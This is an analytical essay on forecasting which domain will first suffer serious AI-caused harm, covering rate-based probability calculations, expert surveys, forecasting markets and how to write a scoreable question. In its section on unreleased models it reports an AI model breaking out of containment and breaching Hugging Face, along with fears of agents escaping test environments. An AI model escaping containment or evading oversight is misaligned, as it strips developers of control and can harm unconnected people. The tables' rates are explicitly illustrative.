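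There is good evidence that weak defences contributed to harm in individual cases, but they poorly explain the order in which domains suffer harm. The Tumbler Ridge shooter used a second account to return to ChatGPT after a ban, and adding a check against a second sensor appears to have ended the MCAS crashes. But no published study shows fewer injuries or deaths after a chatbot company improved its safeguards, and products under identical rules differ widely in their errors. Forecasters should treat weak defences as a cause of harm, but give the strength of a domain's rules less weight than how many people use AI there, who they are and what an error can do to them.

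## Turning the comparison into a forecast

The rate at which a domain produces serious harms depends on how much people use AI in it, who those people are and how much damage an error can do. A forecaster who estimates this rate for every domain can calculate which one is likely to produce a serious harm first.

### From rates to probabilities

Suppose that serious harms in each domain occur independently of one another and at a constant average rate. The chance that a particular domain has the first one is then

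chance of coming first = rate in that domain ÷ sum of the rates in all domains

In any short period, the chance of a harm in a domain is proportional to that domain's rate of harm. If a harm occurs, the chance that it is in that domain is therefore the domain's share of the total rate across all domains. If the rates are constant, this share is the same however long it takes for the first harm to occur.

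All the rates in this table are illustrative. A standard that accepted allegations, for example, would give consumer chat a much higher figure.

| Domain | Serious harms a year | Chance of coming first |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | 2 | 71% |
| Cars | 0.5 | 18% |
| Medical devices | 0.3 | 11% |
| Aviation | 0.01 | 0.4% |

The rates add up to 2.81, and 2 ÷ 2.81 is 71%. For harms as common as single deaths, "first" means the first after a chosen start date.

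The same assumptions give the chance of at least one harm within a number of years:

1 − e^(−total rate × years)

With a total rate of 2.81, the chance of at least one harm within a year is 94%.

The result depends mostly on the largest rate, which is the one for consumer chat. If the aviation rate were ten times as high, consumer chat would still have a 69% chance of coming first, but halving the consumer chat rate would lower that chance to 55%. Improving the count of chatbot harms is therefore more useful than refining the tiny figure for aviation.

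### What happens at a hundred deaths

For a higher threshold, the forecaster multiplies each rate by the share of serious harms that would reach that threshold. The shares below are also invented, and aviation's is the highest because airliners are large.

| Domain | Serious harms a year | Share that kill at least 100 people in one event | Such events a year | Chance of coming first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
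| Consumer chat | 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00002 | 0.6% |
| Cars | 0.5 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00005 | 1.5% |
| Medical devices | 0.3 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 9% |
| Aviation | 0.01 | 3 in 10 | 0.003 | 89% |

Aviation moves from last to first even though its defences haven't changed. But the total rate is now so low that the average wait for such an event would be about 300 years. The 89% is the probability that the event happens in aviation, given that it happens in one of these four domains. The first such event will probably come from a domain that isn't in the table.

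Warfare is an obvious candidate to add after the Minab strike. If it had one such event every ten years, a rate of 0.1 per year, it would have a 97% chance of coming first, and aviation's chance would drop to 3%. Leaving out a domain can therefore distort a forecast far more than a poor estimate for one that is included.

### Shared models and independence

The formula assumes that harms in different domains are statistically independent. This is doubtful for AI because companies use the same model in many products. Anthropic's Claude, for example, is both a consumer chatbot and part of the Pentagon's targeting platform.

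A shared influence changes a domain's chance of coming first only if it changes the domains' rates by different proportions. If better models doubled the use of AI everywhere, and with it every rate in the first table, the wait would be shorter but consumer chat would still have a 71% chance (4 ÷ 5.62). A flaw in a language model, however, might multiply the rate for consumer chat by ten and leave the rate for cars unchanged, which would raise consumer chat's chance to 96%.

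A shared flaw can also cause harm in several domains within days. The order of harm then depends on who installs the new version first, how quickly an error injures someone and who notices. Harm would often appear first in consumer products, because their makers can update them overnight while a hospital may stay on an older version for months. It would look like the result of weak defences in that domain, even though all the domains had the same flaw.

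Dependence matters even more for the chance that anything happens at all. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

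1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%

If all 18 came from the same underlying failure, the probability would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures because the outcomes are likely to be correlated, and they did not ask the experts for a joint probability.

### Updating the rates

A rate is the product of exposure, dangerous failures per use and the share that defences let through, so a forecaster can update each part separately. Suppose that the new companion-chatbot laws reduce the share of dangerous conversations that get through by a quarter, while use grows by half:

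2 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 2.25 a year

Each conversation is safer, but the number of harms rises. Suppose the FDA's looser guidance on decision-support software also doubles the rate of harm from medical software, from 0.3 to 0.6. The chance that the first harm comes from consumer chat then falls from 71% to 67%, even though chat's own rate has risen.

Looser rules don't cause AI accidents until somebody uses AI where the rules apply. For example, faster licensing of American reactors doesn't change the rate of AI accidents in reactor control while no reactor is controlled by AI, though it could shorten the time before one is.

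*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* shows how large experts think such changes can be. The median estimate among 46 specialists for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, and fell to 0.4% if companies and governments then adopted safeguards. One of those abilities was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median respondent expected this after 2030, but models could already do it when the researchers checked. A forecaster still using 0.3% would have been assuming that models lacked an ability they already had.

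#### The European postponement

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The start date for sensitive uses, which the European Commission says include critical infrastructure, education, employment and border control, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The start date for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

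Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. At the time of that update, they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

Because of the postponement, a forecaster who expected European rates to fall from August 2026 should move that fall to a later date. The postponement does not by itself raise any rate, because the duties had never applied. It will probably also delay the serious-incident reports that the Act requires from makers of high-risk systems, so forecasters will wait longer for better data. The Act's transparency rules for chatbots started on time in August 2026, so for a while Europe is adding rules for consumer chat faster than for AI in critical infrastructure.

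How much a future start date matters depends on the harm threshold. At the total rate of 2.81 from the first table, the chance of a year without serious harm is only 6%, so duties that start in December 2027 could hardly affect which domain comes first. At a threshold of a hundred deaths, with warfare included, the chance of a year without such an event is about 90%, so changes in 2027 and 2028 matter a good deal.

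### Consumer tools in regulated workplaces

A nurse can ask a chatbot on her phone to convert a dose, and an aircraft mechanic can ask one to summarise a maintenance instruction. Neither the regulator's approval process nor the employer's covers a tool that staff use on their own initiative, even though regulators may have kept AI out of the infusion pump and the aircraft. This is one way learned AI could affect a strictly regulated domain long before anyone certifies it.

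The workplace still has other defences. A pharmacist may notice the wrong dose, and a second mechanic may inspect the repair, so a chatbot's mistake is probably less dangerous there than at home. The protection weakens if the colleague who checks the work asks the same chatbot.

These harms also make it unclear which domain an event belongs to. Suppose that informal use in hospitals adds 0.4 serious harms a year to the first table. Consumer chat then has a 62% chance of coming first if these count as medical harms because of where they happened, and a 75% chance if they count as consumer-chat harms because of the product involved. A forecaster has to choose between these rules in advance, and classifying by product tests the claim better because it was the product that went unreviewed.

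The real rate is hard to estimate. Staff who break an employer's rule have little reason to mention it, and an incident report may record a wrong dose without mentioning AI. Anonymous surveys and a question about AI on hospital incident forms would help. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey rated health care as highly vulnerable to overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it (a median of 4 out of 5), but they were giving an opinion about the whole sector and did not measure informal use.

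### Two contenders outside the contrast

#### AI-assisted cyberattacks

A comparison between chatbots and strictly regulated machines leaves out people who use AI to attack computer systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 "a marked rise" in such attacks since September, according to CyberScoop. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but were not a new kind of attack. It also said good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

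Protection against these attacks depends largely on the victim's defences. An attack that shuts down a hospital's systems can kill patients even if the hospital uses no AI, and strict rules for medical AI would not help. The attacker may also be using a freely downloadable model, which its maker can't withdraw.

In October, Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were preparing for a large AI event. They thought it would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months, or between April and October 2027. These insiders know the technology well, but Curi gives no threshold for "major" and no probabilities, so nobody can score the forecast. An OpenAI spokesperson said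 the company does not treat its scenarios as inevitable.

Most damage from cybercrime also comes from many separate crimes. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, including crimes that didn't involve AI. AI could add billions to annual losses without causing any single event large enough to meet a high threshold.

#### Models that companies have not released

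An AI company uses its newest models internally before it sells them, and some may never go on sale. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) recounts the July 2026 news that an OpenAI model had broken out of containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The article's sources also worry about a group of agents escaping a company's test environment.

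The number of users is a misleading measure of exposure to these models. Few people use them, but one model can run as thousands of agents and might harm people who have no connection with the company. A rule that requires approval before sale can't prevent this harm, because the models haven't been sold. The main defences are the company's own containment and monitoring.

Restrictions on release could make this contender more important. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction would reduce public exposure, but the company could still run the model internally unless the restriction covered that too.

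### What published forecasts rely on

Goedecke predicted in June 2025 that the first big language-model disaster would probably involve an agent, because agents act without a person in between. He thought the most plausible case was an "AI-powered Robodebt", in which a government or company connects an agent to a debt-recovery, health-care or housing system and the agent wrongly pursues, refuses or evicts many people.

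That mechanism is sound, but Goedecke trusts the person too much. At Minab, people approved the target and the missiles still hit a school. He also considered a mass shooting encouraged by a chatbot, but doubted that language models could persuade anyone to commit one. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits may test the weaker idea that a chatbot could contribute to a shooting without being the reason for it.

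He compares AI with earlier technologies. The first railway disaster with mass casualties came 17 years after the first public passenger locomotive, and the first airline disaster came 11 years after the first passenger flight. The same gaps would put a language-model disaster between 2033 and 2039. But the railway accident killed at least 50 people and the airline accident killed 12 passengers, so the two gaps are based on different thresholds for a disaster. ChatGPT also gained users much faster than railways or airlines did, which suggests a shorter wait.

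Past accidents also give some reason to expect early AI harm in medicine. The Therac-25 overdoses happened after designers replaced hardware locks with software, and a company could make the same mistake with an AI system that guides treatment. This mechanism is well documented, but device accidents usually harm patients one at a time, so it gives more reason to expect an early fatality from medical AI than an early disaster.

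The best recent survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked AI experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) and the public how likely an AI-driven event is to cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon, and consumer chatbots were not among these leading sources.

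If such an event happens at all, experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that it will happen by 2031 and an even chance that it will happen by 2035. For the experts, that makes the overall chance by 2035 about

0.62 × 0.5 = 31%

A constant rate of 4% a year would give almost the same figures for 2035 and 2050, so the competing-rates formula's assumption of constant rates is fairly close to what these experts believe. The survey closed three months before officials told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed to the Minab strike. Forecasters who now count that strike as AI-driven should probably raise their estimates for military systems.

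The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study also ranked consumer harms low when only severe harms count. They placed overreliance and unsafe use, probably the closest category to chatbot dependence, 20th of 24 by severity, although it was eighth among the risks that worried them most. They gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, or 12% if governments and companies take cost-effective precautions.

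Questions on forecasting platforms are narrower. The table includes figures from Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, and *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, a Metaculus question by dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) that covered AI cyberattacks up to the end of 2024.

| Source | Date of figure | Event | Chance |
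|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Late 2025 | AI malfunction with at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032 | 80% |
| Metaculus | Late 2025 | The same with at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | 40% |
| Manifold | May 2026 | Loss of control that causes over $100 million in damage in 2026 | 25% |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Early 2026 | AI-enabled attack by a state that significantly disrupts a G20 country's infrastructure before July 2026 | 15% |
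| dschwarz and will_aldred | Closed at the end of 2024 | Infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion, widely attributed to an AI cyberattack | 1%, and it did not happen |

The 80% figure implies about one such event every four years, compared with one every 25 years for the institute's experts. Much of that gap may come from the different damage thresholds, $1 billion and $100 billion. But Metaculus forecasters also gave a 40% chance to an event with at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage before 2032, while the experts' answers imply only about a 16% chance of a much smaller event by 2031. The two groups therefore disagree about the risk, and averaging their numbers would hide that disagreement.

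Some probabilities on forecasting platforms come from very few people. In December 2025, Manifold showed a 70% chance that people would blame AI for at least 1,000 deaths by the end of 2035, but only three people had traded on that question.

### Writing a question that can be scored

Existing questions show where disputes arise. The RAND question required somebody to attribute the attack to a state, which can take longer than the question stays open. In Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, a disaster counts if a person tells an AI to cause it and leaves the planning to the AI, but not if the AI only helps with research. Many real cyberattacks would fall between these two cases.

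A question about where machine learning will first contribute to 100 deaths in one event could cover the period from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2031, with these rules:

- **Cause.** A court, regulator or official investigator must publish a finding that the system passes the but-for test.
- **Time.** The date of the event decides which came first. Findings count if they appear by the end of 2033, and the question stays open until then because an earlier event may get a later finding.
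- **Domain.** The product decides, not the place. A consumer chatbot that misleads a nurse counts as consumer chat. Attacks on computer systems have their own category unless armed forces carry them out, in which case they count as warfare. So do unreleased models that act without anyone directing them to cause harm.
- **Answers.** The list must include "another domain" and "no such event".
- **Disputes.** A panel that the organisers name in advance decides unclear cases. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a "resolution council" of this kind for questions with no clear source.

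Requiring an official finding favours domains with accident investigators, and a second version that accepts good evidence from journalists or researchers would show by how much.

A forecaster multiplies each domain's chance of coming first by the chance that at least one event happens before the deadline. With the invented rates for events that kill a hundred people, including 0.1 a year for warfare, the chance of at least one event in five years is 40%. The forecast is then 39% for warfare, about 1% for aviation, almost nothing for the other domains and 60% for no event.

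The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, adds up the squared differences between these probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome. This forecast would score 0.31 if nothing happened, 0.73 if warfare came first and 1.49 if aviation did.

A single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events with a 1% chance do sometimes happen. A set of questions with thresholds of one, ten and a hundred deaths, with some questions closing every year, would give forecasters a record to learn from before the largest question closes.
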